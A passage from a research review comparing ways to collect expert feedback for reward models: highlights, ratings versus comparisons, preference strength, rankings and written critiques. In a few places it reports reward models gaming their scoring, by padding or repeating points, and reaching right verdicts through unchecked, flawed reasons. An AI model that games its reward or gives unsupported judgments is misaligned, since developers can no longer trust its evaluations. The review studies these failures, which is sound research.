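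With 1,600 training reviews, highlights raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. But if highlighting doubles the time per review, 800 highlighted reviews take as long as 1,600 plain labels. Those 800 gave 89.3% accuracy, 0.8 points more than the 1,600 plain labels. Highlighting only half of the 800 gave 89.2% and would take a quarter less time. If reading takes up nearly all of the time, highlighting barely reduces the number of reviews an annotator can finish, so the 3.7-point gain at 1,600 reviews is the relevant one.

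Annotators differ in how much they highlight. In *Modeling Annotators*, Zaidan and Eisner (2008) therefore learned each annotator's habits together with the classifier, using

$$p(y, r \mid x) = p_\theta(y \mid x)\; p_\phi(r \mid x, y, \theta)$$

where r is the set of highlights, θ the classifier's parameters and φ the annotator's style. The model can then learn that one person highlights sparingly, instead of treating everything they left unmarked as irrelevant. This improved accuracy for every annotator tested and used the highlights more effectively than the earlier method.

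In *Babble Labble*, Hancock, Varma and colleagues (2018) asked annotators for a written reason, which a program turned into a rule for labeling other sentences automatically. For example, an annotator might say that two people are married because the words "his wife" appear right before the second person's name. According to a summary of the work, *Training classifiers with natural language explanations*, giving a label and a reason took about twice as long as giving a label alone. Yet Hancock and colleagues found that users could train classifiers of similar quality 5 to 100 times faster, because each rule applied to many unlabeled examples. Faults in research reports rarely follow such simple word patterns, so a reward model would have to recognize the same fault in different wording.

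Equal-time tests have mixed results. In *ER-Test*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) found that crowd workers needed 141 seconds to label the sentiment of a short movie review, 110 seconds to highlight the reasons for an existing label, and 263 seconds to do both. They used these times to calculate how many annotations workers could make in a given period, then trained classifiers on that many. On kinds of reviews the classifier hadn't seen in training, 30 minutes of highlighting already labeled examples helped about as much as 24 hours of new labels. With 48 hours, new labels worked better than highlights alone. The 30-minute result is fragile because it relied on highlights for only 16 examples and results varied considerably between training runs.

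Highlighting existing examples works well for short reviews because rereading them is quick. For long reports, experts would have to give their reasons in the same session as their verdict or spend another hour rereading the report.

Specialists' highlights can also be less useful than more labeled documents. In *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text*, Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained models on about 87,000 pathology reports to identify where a cancer began. Adding 96,679 highlighted passages raised their standard model's accuracy from 88.5% to 88.8%, while adding the same number of new labeled reports raised it to 90.3%. They recommend spending annotators' time on new reports if accuracy is the goal. But they compared equal numbers of items rather than equal annotation time. The passages averaged 14 words and the reports almost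 600, so a specialist who has already read a report could probably highlight a passage much faster than read and label a new report.

### Whether reasons reduce the number of preferences needed

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, tested reasons with preference pairs. They trained a language model to predict the preferred answer and also to write the reason for the preference. This adds a term to the DPO loss for each pair:

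$$-\gamma \log \pi(r \mid x,\; y_w \succ y_l)$$

Here r is the reason, y_w the preferred answer, y_l the other answer, and γ the weight on learning the reason. On one dataset of chatbot answers, the model trained with reasons needed 3,000 pairs to beat the starting model about 60% of the time, while the model trained without them needed 9,000. The model trained with reasons also gave answers less than a fifth as long, which suggests that reasons can counter the tendency to reward length.

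However, language models wrote the reasons after seeing both answers and which one was preferred. By the data processing inequality, these reasons can't add information about what the person choosing was thinking beyond what the answers and the choice already provide. The gain must come from the writing model's own knowledge or from making existing information easier to learn. The experiment shows that a model can learn from reasons, but it doesn't measure how much an expert's own reasons would help. They could help more, because an expert may have noticed something that a model would miss.

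Just and colleagues also found that the quality of the reasons matters greatly. A model trained on shuffled reasons, each attached to the wrong pair, won less than 1% of comparisons against the model trained on the correct reasons. A model trained on reasons with their meaning reversed won 10% and lost 87%. Hasty or mistaken reasons from a tired expert could therefore do more harm than giving no reasons.

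General reasons, such as clarity or directness, helped the model learn faster than detailed ones, probably because they apply to many pairs. An expert who criticizes report C could therefore add one sentence stating the general principle that training and test data must be separate, which may help the reward model judge other reports.

### The extra time after an hour of reading

In these studies, giving reasons added half a minute to two and a half minutes per judgment, even though the time for the judgment itself varied much more.

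| Judgment | Time without reasons | Time added by reasons | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie review, four annotators (Zaidan and colleagues) | 28–104 seconds | 34–145 seconds | 58–351% |
| Short movie review (Joshi and colleagues) | 141 seconds | 122 seconds | 87% |
| Two long answers (CH-Wang and colleagues) | 419 seconds | 36 seconds | 9% |

The ranges for Zaidan and colleagues are estimates from their annotation rates, which imply that each highlighted phrase added about 5 to 13 seconds. Suppose an expert compares two hour-long reports in 125 minutes and marks ten passages in each. At 13 seconds per mark, the twenty marks add just over 4 minutes, or 3.5%, so they are worth collecting if they make each comparison at least 3.5% more useful for training. The same marks would add 62% to the time for a 419-second comparison. If the expert also spends a minute explaining each mark, the extra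 time for the hour-long reports rises to 24 minutes, or 19%.

This estimate assumes that the expert already knows what is wrong. CH-Wang and colleagues told their annotators to skim the source document, and only three of the 19 reasons for disliking a passage concerned wrong facts or sources. Annotators could give most of the others, such as that the passage was too wordy or generic, without checking anything.

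An expert reading a research report may suspect a fault but need more time to confirm it. To check whether report C's test prompts also appear in its training data, for example, they may need to open both datasets and search for matches. If each check takes 15 minutes and each report needs three checks, judging the pair takes another 90 minutes, or 72% more time. This is plausible, since the scientists who checked reviewers' criticisms of papers from Nature-family journals needed about three hours per paper.

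Some of that checking is necessary in any format. If the suspected overlap would decide which report is better, a careful expert has to investigate it even for a plain comparison. Marking passages adds checking time only when the expert investigates faults that wouldn't change the verdict. Letting experts label a fault as unconfirmed would avoid many of those checks, and the developer could then request the few that matter most.

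Marked passages can also slightly speed up a second person's check. In *Honest Students from Untrusted Teachers* (2022), people took a median of 322 seconds to decide whether a passage supported an answer. Highlighting the relevant evidence saved about 21 seconds and made their decisions more accurate. A second expert verifying only one marked claim in a long report might save much more time by skipping most of the text.

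## Reward models trained on ratings, comparisons and rankings of the same outputs

Two formats that take an expert the same amount of time can give a reward model different amounts of information. The most direct test is to collect both kinds of judgment for the same outputs and train a reward model on each. Few public datasets allow this, because most contain only comparisons or only ratings. A rating is a single score for an output, the simplest kind of rubric score.

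### Adding comparisons to outputs that already had ratings

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) released comparisons of two answers to each of about 10,000 prompts. They had already published ratings of the same answers. For each pair, three to five annotators rated both answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities, then said whether one was slightly better, better or much better than the other and wrote a short justification. Annotators couldn't declare a tie, but they could reject both answers.

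The annotators often disagreed about the direction or strength of a preference, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.49. The team averaged the three most similar judgments of each pair, then dropped pairs on which even those three differed widely or canceled out. This raised agreement to 0.88 because it removed most of the disagreements. The filtering left 6,766 pairs for training and 352 for validation. With expert judgments, the same filter would discard about 30% of the pairs after the experts had spent hours reading them.

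Wang and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model has to prefer the better of two answers. Some versions learned by regression to predict the ratings. Others learned from the comparisons, using the plain Bradley-Terry loss or one of two variants that include the strength of the preference:

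$$\text{margin: } -\log\sigma(\Delta-m), \qquad \text{scaled: } -m\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

Here Δ is the preferred answer's score minus the other's, and m is 1, 2 or 3 for a slight, ordinary or strong preference. The margin loss requires a wider score gap for a stronger preference. The scaled loss treats a pair with a strong preference as if it appeared three times in the data. If annotators strongly prefer an answer and the reward model scores it 1 point higher than the other, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. Wang and colleagues suggest that losses as high as the margin loss on correct predictions can push the reward model away from those predictions.

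| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five ratings | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, plain or margin loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then comparisons with scaled loss | 93.7 |
| The same, with comparisons derived from the ratings | 92.9 |
| Comparisons with scaled loss, then regression on helpfulness | 92.2 |

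The best regression model scored 93.0 and the best comparison model scored 92.7. The sampling error with 2,985 tasks is about half a point, so the two are effectively tied. The team concluded that the format matters little if training uses everything the annotators recorded, including how strong their preferences were.

Training on ratings and then on comparisons raised the score to 93.7. Comparisons derived from the ratings gave no such gain, so the annotators' direct comparisons must have contained information that the ratings lacked. One likely source is pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, because annotators still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of them. Training on comparisons first worked badly, probably because it produces scores far outside the 0-to-4 range that regression has to match.

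The gain from combining the formats may be smaller than 0.7 points. The team chose among saved versions of each model by their RewardBench scores, which favors lucky results. When they removed 42 training prompts that partly overlapped with the benchmark, the combined model scored 93.3. Even a small gain could be worthwhile for long reports, though. If an expert spends two hours reading and rating two reports, and then five minutes comparing them, the comparison adds about 4% to the time.

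The justifications were less useful. A reward model trained to write one before choosing an answer scored 88.1, while the same design trained to output only the choice scored 90.0. But the annotators' justifications had no fixed structure and averaged only about 100 words.

### When ratings and comparisons disagree

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, found much more disagreement between the two formats. They separately collected 1-to-7 ratings and comparisons of short answers written by Alpaca-7B, an early chat model. They then converted the ratings into comparisons, treating equal ratings as a tie. The converted ratings differed from the direct comparisons on 59% of the 500 pairs that people judged and 58% of the 42,000 that GPT-3.5-Turbo judged.

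In most of these conflicts, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. This happened for 45% of the human-judged pairs, and the formats produced opposite winners for another 14%. When both produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time.

Much of the disagreement between ratings and comparisons may be ordinary noise. Bansal and colleagues also checked one person's comparisons against the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side declared a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Ratings and comparisons agree 63% of the time under the same scoring, so changing the format seems to alter the verdict about as often as changing the annotator. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, preferences correlated at 0.90 with differences in helpfulness ratings, but the same people gave both in one sitting and the team had removed outliers.

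Some conflicts between ratings and comparisons seem to come from the format. For one pair of answers, the people comparing them preferred the denser one and found the other dull, but the people rating them marked the denser one down heavily for being dense and not following the instructions.

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on 24,600 ratings and another on 46,500 comparisons. All of this feedback came from GPT-3.5-Turbo because they had too few human judgments. Each reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca answers to each of 553 new instructions. People judged these picks against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, using both ratings and comparisons. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate.

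| How people evaluated the answers | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| By comparing them | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| By rating them | +5.0 | +4.3 |

Comparisons appear to train a reward model twice as well as ratings when the evaluation uses only comparisons, but an evaluation using only ratings shows a gap of just 0.7 points on 553 instructions, which could easily be chance.

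Testing reward models with only one feedback format can't distinguish a better model from one that was trained on that format. Suppose people pay more attention to accuracy when comparing answers and to completeness when rating them. A reward model trained on comparisons would learn to favor accurate answers, and evaluators who compare its picks with another model's would prefer them for the same reason. Its advantage would shrink if they rated the same picks instead.

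The evaluations in *HelpSteer2-Preference* may have the same bias toward comparisons. RewardBench consists of pairs, which should favor reward models trained on comparisons, so the regression model's equal score is more impressive than it looks. Wang and colleagues also used DPO to train one policy on the annotators' comparisons and another on comparisons derived from their ratings. The first had a win rate of 40.4% on the AlpacaEval benchmark and the second 32.6%, but an AI judge measured both by comparing answers, which may have favored the first. For research reports, developers could avoid this bias by testing whether a reward model detects deliberately inserted flaws, because the right answer doesn't depend on either format.

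### What the strength of a preference adds

Developers often record how strong preferences are and then discard that information. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) report in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that Meta recorded four levels of preference strength for Llama 3, then merged the top two and dropped every pair with a weaker preference. If each pair took two hours to read, this would waste a lot of expert time, especially since outputs from one policy are often close in quality, which makes weak preferences more likely.

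Liu and colleagues instead turn each answer into a label Z between 0 and 1, an estimate of the share of people who would prefer the first output. The loss is

$$-Z\log\sigma(r_1-r_2)-(1-Z)\log\sigma(r_2-r_1)$$

Suppose 80% of people would prefer the first output. A forced choice produces a label of 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, with a variance of 0.16. If annotators can also declare a tie, worth 0.5, they could give the same average by choosing the first output 60% of the time and a tie 40% of the time, and the variance falls to 0.06. If everyone chose "slightly better" and that label was worth 0.8, the variance would be zero. Finer labels therefore have less noise, provided they are right on average. To help make them so, Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that output.

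The experiments used two small models and labels simulated by a much larger reward model. The table shows average RewardBench accuracy over five training runs.

| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels (forced choice) | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels (with ties) | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

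Most of the gain came from allowing ties. These results probably overstate the gain from human labels, because the simulated labels were right on average, as the theory assumes, while real annotators may use the levels inconsistently. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, using preference strength raised the score by 1.2 points with the scaled loss but did not raise it with the margin loss.

Liu and colleagues also trained reward models on 32,768 pairs while varying the share of ties. When 75% of the pairs were ties, accuracy was 77.5% for Llama and 82.4% for Gemma, compared with 76.6% and 83.2% without ties. Near ties seem about as useful as clear verdicts, as long as the data contain some of both. With ties alone, accuracy fell below 50%, since a reward model can fit them all by giving every output the same score.

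Someone still has to decide which number stands for "slightly better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) avoids this by learning from the data how large a score difference corresponds to each level. Its reward models predicted the strength of held-out preferences to within one level about 85% of the time. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) asks annotators to express the strength of their preferences as willingness to pay, because people often find it hard to put a number on an output's quality.

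### Label quantity, errors and the choice of pairs

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, varied the number of comparisons (5,000 to 40,000), the share of wrong labels (5% to 38%) and the choice of pairs in more than 12,000 training runs. An existing reward model supplied the labels in place of annotators and made more mistakes when the two answers were close in quality. The reward models tested were small networks or decision trees that read a language model's fixed representation of each answer. Sun and colleagues scored them by how well they picked the best of 500 answers.

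More labels generally helped and more errors hurt, but the best training method depended on the error rate. The Bradley-Terry model worked best when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. With more errors, it did worse than a classifier that predicts from a single answer whether that answer won its comparison. By the earlier estimates, GDPval's experts were wrong about 18% of the time and single conference reviewers about 32%, so the classifier may suit expert labels better. Nobody knows whether this holds for reward models made by training an entire language model, as most developers do.

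Choosing pairs that differ more in quality can partly make up for less discerning annotators. Sun and colleagues calculated that if answer quality is normally distributed and annotators judge 67% of random pairs correctly, doubling the spread in quality raises this to 78%, as does making the annotators twice as sensitive to differences. In their simulations, a reward model trained on the two middle answers out of ten often failed to improve on the base model, while one trained on the best and worst did much better. Two random answers to the same prompt were usually about as close in quality as the middle two.

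This seems to conflict with the result that evenly matched pairs provide the most Fisher information. But that result is about the score difference between two particular outputs, whereas a reward model has to learn which features make any output good. If two outputs differ by x in a single feature, one comparison has Fisher information

$$x^2\,p(1-p)$$

about that feature's weight. Two near copies have p close to 0.5, but x is close to zero, so comparing them teaches the reward model almost nothing. With a single feature, the most informative pair is one in which the better output wins about 92% of the time.

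Sun and colleagues also compared answers to different prompts. This produced better reward models than comparing answers to the same prompt, especially when those answers were similar. The method might not work for research reports. Their simulated annotator scored every answer on one scale, but an expert asked to compare a report on lie detection with a report on another topic may prefer the one with the more interesting question. It would be safer to have several models write reports on the same question, which also increases the spread in quality.

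### Learning from rankings

Rankings are still common in training data. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) describes a collection of 436,000 preference samples, 35% of which rank more than two answers. Many developers split such rankings into pairs, so each answer in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs. To prevent overfitting to these repeated answers, InstructGPT's developers kept all the pairs from a ranking in one training example.

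For a ranking of K answers, the loss is the average over all its pairs:

$$-\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{(w,l)}\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)$$

The sum runs over every pair in which the labeler placed answer w above answer l. The reward model processes each answer only once and updates its parameters once for the whole ranking. However, averaging over the pairs gives a ranking of nine answers no more weight than a single comparison. The developer may want to give the ranking more weight when an expert has read nine long reports instead of two.

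*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* compares rankings with pairs by training simulated robot arms, using GPT-5.6 Luna to rank images of their progress. Reward models that learned from rankings, either whole or split into pairs, produced the most successful robots on two of three tasks. The evidence for whole rankings is weakened because the comparison uses their best result from three ranking lengths on each task. The experiment also counts queries to the AI model, which can process several images at once without tiring, whereas an expert would have to read each additional report.

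### More outputs per prompt or more prompts

With a fixed number of outputs, a developer can use many prompts with a few outputs each or fewer prompts with more outputs each. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) compares these options using solutions to math problems. For example, a dataset of 55,000 solutions can have 5 for each of 11,000 questions or 40 for each of an eighth as many. At equal dataset sizes, reward models trained on more questions consistently did better, and their advantage was larger when they picked from 64 solutions instead of 4.

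Test sets, unlike training sets, seem to benefit more from additional outputs per prompt than from additional prompts. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports that, with the total number of outputs fixed, accuracy on test sets with more outputs per prompt was generally a better guide to the quality of the resulting policy. A developer might therefore spread expert judgments across many questions for training but concentrate them on fewer questions for testing.

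Other experiments add outputs without reducing the number of prompts. In *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025), a Llama model had a win rate of 45% when trained on the best and worst of five answers per prompt, and 32% when trained on the best and worst of two. *DCRM* (2025) reports that going from five answers to eight raised another model's win rate only from 22.4% to 23.4%, perhaps because the answers all came from one model and varied too little. With long reports, going from two answers to five would require 2.5 times as much reading, and going from five to eight would require 60% more.

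### Equal labels, equal outputs and equal time

None of these experiments held expert time equal. Liu et al. and Sun et al. kept the number of labels the same in their main comparisons, while *Does RLHF Scale?* kept the number of solutions the same. The two tests of ratings against comparisons used the same pool of outputs for both formats but different numbers of labels.

When experts spend nearly all their time reading, labeling the same outputs takes about the same time in each format. Using the same number of labels would favor comparisons over ratings, because an expert has to read two outputs for each comparison and only one for each rating.

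| Test | What the researchers held equal | Reading needed if each output took an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings or comparisons (Wang and colleagues) | Prompts and outputs, before filtering | Same for both |
| Ratings or comparisons (Bansal and colleagues) | Pool of outputs | About the same for both |
| Two, three or five levels of preference (Liu and colleagues) | Number of pairs | Same for all |
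| Same or different prompts (Sun and colleagues) | Number of pairs | Same, plus the background to more questions |
| More questions or more solutions (*Does RLHF Scale?*) | Number of solutions | Same, plus the background to more questions |
| Best and worst of two or of five (*Finding the Sweet Spot*) | Number of prompts | 2.5 times as much for five |

The result that favors more questions may not apply to long reports, because math solutions can be checked one at a time. A fifth solution to a problem adds one correct-or-wrong label, whereas a fifth report on a question adds four comparisons, one with each earlier report. In eight hours, an expert could read four reports on each of two questions and rank each set, giving up to 9.2 bits. Reading two reports on each of four questions would take about as long but give only four comparisons, or up to 4 bits. To find out whether the extra comparisons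 outweigh the narrower range of questions, researchers would have to give experts equal time under both plans and test the resulting reward models on new questions.

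## Reward models trained on experts' written critiques

An expert who has compared two reports can add a few sentences on why one is better. Most developers who train generative reward models don't use these explanations. They have the model assess each pair several times and reward every assessment that ends with the expert's choice, even if it got there for a bad reason.

### Right preferences for wrong reasons

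*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a request for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. A human expert compared two sets of ads and preferred set B, mainly because set A left out the product's name and exceeded the limit. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also preferred B. o3 checked the lengths and made three of the expert's four points, while o3-mini made none. It praised B for its emoji and for a heading that described the ads as under 100 characters, without checking their lengths.

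In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, which calls its method RM-NLHF, Wang and colleagues measured how often models pick the right answer but write a critique that doesn't match the annotators' main points. They used pairs of chat answers for which annotators had explained their choices. Among right picks, the mismatch rate was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44% for a specialized reward model with 7 billion parameters. On math problems, models almost never reached the right answer through invalid reasoning, because there are so many possible answers that bad reasoning rarely produces the right one.

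These rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured a 12% rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro on pairs from the same dataset. They had Gemini 3 Pro merge the annotators' comments into one reference critique, then judge whether other models' critiques captured its core reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro may match a reference written by another Gemini model more easily, which could lower its rate. Stronger models generally had lower rates, so current models' rates are probably lower still.

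A mismatch doesn't prove that a critique is wrong, because two people can prefer the same answer for different good reasons. In CH-Wang and colleagues' experiment, annotators agreed moderately on which answer was better but hardly at all on the passages and reasons. The models' rates would be easier to interpret if we also knew how often one annotator's critique fails the same test against another's.

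There is better evidence that training on preferences alone makes critiques worse. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, a model's critiques covered 25% of the annotators' reasons before this training and 21% after. The share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. When Lai and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way, its accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct verdicts that had flawed reasons also rose, from 40% to 47%. The model learns to skip careful checking because it takes effort and rarely changes the reward.

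Flawed reasons also seem to harm the policy. Lai and colleagues trained the same policy against two reward models with accuracies of 74.1% and 74.7%. The policy improved under the first but got much worse under the second. The second model gave flawed reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for the first. Across the reward models in their experiments, the policy's average score correlated at 0.95 with the share of pairs that had both the right verdict and sound reasons, but at only 0.37 with accuracy. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, but they fit Malik and colleagues' finding that benchmark accuracy often fails to predict how well a policy will do.

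### Checking a model's critique against a human one

RM-NLHF gives the reward model a bonus when it picks the right answer and its core arguments match the annotator's with an F1 score above 0.5. An argument counts as core if it is strong enough to justify the choice on its own. Accuracy fell when good critiques that ended in the wrong preference were also rewarded.

The human critique makes this check much more reliable. The team labeled 49 model-written critiques by hand as correct or incorrect. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with these labels 73% of the time when it judged the critiques using only the question and the answers, and 92% when it compared their core arguments with the annotator's. GPT-5 mini, which the team chose for training because it costs less, went from 49% to 86%. The sample is small, and the results would favor the comparison if the labelers could see the annotators' comments.

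If the annotator names a fatal error, the scoring rule counts it as the only human argument, which can oddly penalize a reward model for giving other sound reasons. Suppose the fatal error is that report C tests its classifier on training data, and the reward model finds this error but also gives two other decisive reasons. Its precision is 1/3 and its recall is 1, so its F1 score is exactly 0.5 and it misses the bonus.

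The reward model also learned to exploit the scoring. When the team rewarded recall alone, the reward model listed far too many points. When the reward was the F1 score, it eventually began repeating the same point, so the team had the scoring model give repetitive critiques a zero.

Only 36,255 of the 164,062 pairs in the main training set had human critiques. For the rest, the team trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward from the question, the two answers and the reward model's critique. The team kept updating MetaRM on the critiqued pairs during training because the reward model's critiques change as it learns and a frozen MetaRM became less accurate.

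In a test where half the pairs had human critiques, this worked about as well as having critiques for all of them. But giving the bonus only on the critiqued half worked worse than ignoring critiques. The team attributes this to the two halves giving conflicting signals about the value of a good judgment.

Wang and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter reward model averages 64.8% across seven benchmarks with the critique reward and 61.6% without it. However, the seven scores they list for the model with the critique reward average 63.4%, so the gain is probably 1.9 points rather than 3.2. The critique reward improved the score on all seven benchmarks.

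The gains were larger when the team used the reward models to train policies, one per reward model. A tournament among each policy's answers turned comparisons into scores for training. Averaged over four AI judges, the policy trained with the critique-based reward model won 52% of comparisons and lost 39%. Its lead ranged from about 5 to 23 percentage points, depending on the judge. It also wrote shorter answers, so a preference for longer answers can't explain the result.

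In best-of-8 sampling on programming tasks, the critique-based reward model's picks passed 86% of the time, compared with 75% for the other reward model's picks, which did slightly worse than the policy's ordinary answers (77%).

### Matching separate reasons

Later papers refer to the method in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* as RC-GRPO, where RC stands for rationale consistency. GPT-5 splits each human comment into separate, concrete reasons and drops vague ones. The reward model lists its own reasons in order of importance, and another model matches the two lists one to one. The score is the average precision,

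$$\text{AP}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} P_k\,m_k$$

where n is the number of human reasons, m_k is 1 if the model's k-th reason matches one of them and 0 otherwise, and P_k is the share of its first k reasons that match. A wrong preference reduces the reward to zero.

Suppose the expert gives three reasons and the reward model gives four, two of which match. The score is 0.67 if the matches come first and 0.28 if they come last. RM-NLHF would treat both critiques the same, since both have an F1 score of 0.57. Rewarding the order is useful because models often find the same faults as experts but give damning ones no more weight than minor complaints. Kirgis and colleagues saw this in AI reviews of research papers.

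Training with this reward rather than on preferences alone raised the average score on two benchmarks from 76.8% to 82.9% for a 14-billion-parameter model and from 80.3% to 84.6% for a 30-billion-parameter one. A policy trained against the larger reward model scored 69.1% on creative writing, up from 62.0%. When the team removed the reward for the right preference and kept only the reward for reasons, the reward model's verdicts began to contradict its own critiques.

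The critiques themselves improved mainly on pairs like those in training, where the share of human reasons they covered rose from 25% to 37%. On creative-writing pairs judged by other annotators, the share rose only from 24% to 25%, though training on preferences alone lowered it to 17%.

R-Align uses a simpler rule and rewards a judgment only if the preference is right and a language model accepts the reasons. Policies trained against its reward models scored about 2 points higher on average than those trained against preference-only reward models. But for most of the training data, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference critiques after being told only which answer people preferred. As with the AI-written reasons in Just and colleagues' experiments, the gain doesn't measure what a human critique adds. It even suggests that for chat answers, a strong model's critiques might provide much of the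 same benefit as human ones.

### Turning critiques into rubrics for new pairs

RM-NLHF and RC-GRPO reduce each human critique to a number. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps it as a list of key points, so that a model can learn to write similar lists for pairs of answers that no one has critiqued. Each list applies to one pair, unlike rubrics that experts write in advance.

A strong language model first turns each human critique into key points, such as "report C tests its classifier on prompts from its training data". A rubric generator then learns to write up to five such points from the question and the two answers alone. A verifier checks the reward model's critique against each point and marks it as matched, missing or incorrect. With m, u and e as the numbers of matched, missing and incorrect points, the score is

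$$q=\frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}$$

A critique that matches two points and omits a third scores 0.80. If it contradicts the third point instead, it scores 0.67. A judgment with the right preference earns 1 + 0.5q. Claims that don't correspond to any point have no effect, so the reward model isn't penalized for reporting a real fault that the rubric lacks or one that doesn't exist.

EnGRICH also uses the key points to help the reward model learn from pairs it consistently misjudges. Reinforcement learning here compares eight judgments of the same pair, so the model learns nothing if all eight pick the wrong answer. When that happens, EnGRICH shows the model one of its failed critiques, with the points it missed or got wrong, and prompts it to try again without revealing the right answer. If the new attempt succeeds, it replaces the failed one.

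The rubric generator also keeps learning on pairs without human critiques. Its reward is higher when its rubrics score critiques that led to the right preference above those that led to the wrong one. On pairs with human critiques, its rubrics should also rank the reward model's critiques in the same order as scoring them against the human key points would.

Li and colleagues compared training methods on the same pool of 60,000 preference pairs, 12,000 of which had human critiques. The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks.

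| Training | Pairs used | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitating the human critiques | 12,000 | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Preferences only | 60,000 | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| RC-GRPO | 12,000 | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| RM-NLHF | 60,000 | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 60,000 | 69.2 | 70.3 |

How much the critiques help depends on how training uses them. Training the Qwen model to imitate them word for word made it worse, probably because this also penalizes harmless differences in wording. RM-NLHF did slightly better than preferences alone with Qwen and slightly worse with Gemma, but both differences are small enough to be chance. EnGRICH gained about 3 points with both models from the same 12,000 critiques.

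RC-GRPO's result may matter more for long reports. With Qwen, RC-GRPO matched preference-only training with a fifth of the pairs, which would mean a fifth of the reading. But Li and colleagues didn't train a model on only the preferences from those 12,000 pairs, so the result may be due to the pairs rather than the critiques.

The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to the older methods. Li and colleagues ran RM-NLHF themselves, with a third as many critiques as its developers used. EnGRICH's key points passed through a strong language model, which may have added information the experts didn't provide.

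Most of EnGRICH's advantage came from applying the critiques' criteria to other pairs. When Li and colleagues used the key points only on the 12,000 critiqued pairs, the average fell to 67.2 for Qwen and 67.4 for Gemma, and Gemma's score was no better than with preferences alone. When they stopped training the rubric generator after it had learned from the human critiques, the averages were 66.2 for Qwen and 66.7 for Gemma.

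Li and colleagues tested whether the system needs human critiques at all, since the rubric generator can learn from preferences. They kept all 60,000 preferences and compared using 0, 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000 human critiques. Benchmark scores, the reward model's critiques and the generated rubrics all improved as the number rose, and even a small number of critiques helped. So the critiques added information that the preferences didn't contain, though some of it may have come from the language model that processed the critiques.

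The better reward model also produced a better policy. On a test of following precise instructions, the policy started at 84.8% and fell to 83.7% when trained against the preference-only reward model and to 84.1% with RM-NLHF, but rose to 87.1% with EnGRICH. On creative writing, it rose from 15.2% to 19.2% with the preference-only model, 19.7% with RM-NLHF and 21.4% with EnGRICH.

### How annotators wrote the HelpSteer3 critiques

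RM-NLHF and EnGRICH took their human critiques from *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Its annotators compared two chat answers of about 1,700 characters (roughly 280 words) each and justified their choice in one or two sentences of 10 to 50 words. Three to five people judged each pair independently. Scale AI and, for languages other than English, the company Translated recruited more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science questions and work experience as a software engineer for programming questions. They could search the internet but not use language models.

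A related dataset, *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), contains longer comments. Annotators wrote 50 to 250 words about each answer, beginning with how helpful it was. The comments averaged 438 characters, or about 70 words. Annotators could read both answers before finalizing their comments, which helped them avoid being too harsh about minor problems. The team used comments from three people for each answer because different people notice different faults.

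The gains from RM-NLHF and EnGRICH therefore came from very short critiques, which annotators can probably write in a minute or two. In the earlier *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a reward model did worse when it learned to write justifications before choosing. Those justifications were also short, so the later gains may come more from the training methods than from the length of the critiques.

### Training a policy directly on written feedback

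Developers can also use critiques to improve a policy without a reward model. In *Training language models with language feedback at scale* (2023), Scheurer and colleagues trained a policy to imitate outputs that had been revised and improved in response to feedback.

In *HelpSteer3*, one group of human annotators commented on the answers, and a separate group edited them to address the comments. Some early editors ignored the comments and changed what they personally disliked, so the team had others redo the work and kept the bad edits as examples of what to avoid. The dataset covers 14,461 original answers.

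The team trained one model to write critiques and another to revise answers. Together with a model that drafted the answers, these two models scored 92.7 on the Arena Hard benchmark in March 2025, compared with 90.4 for OpenAI's o1-preview. The system uses critiques each time it answers a question, so it doesn't need to reduce them to a score.

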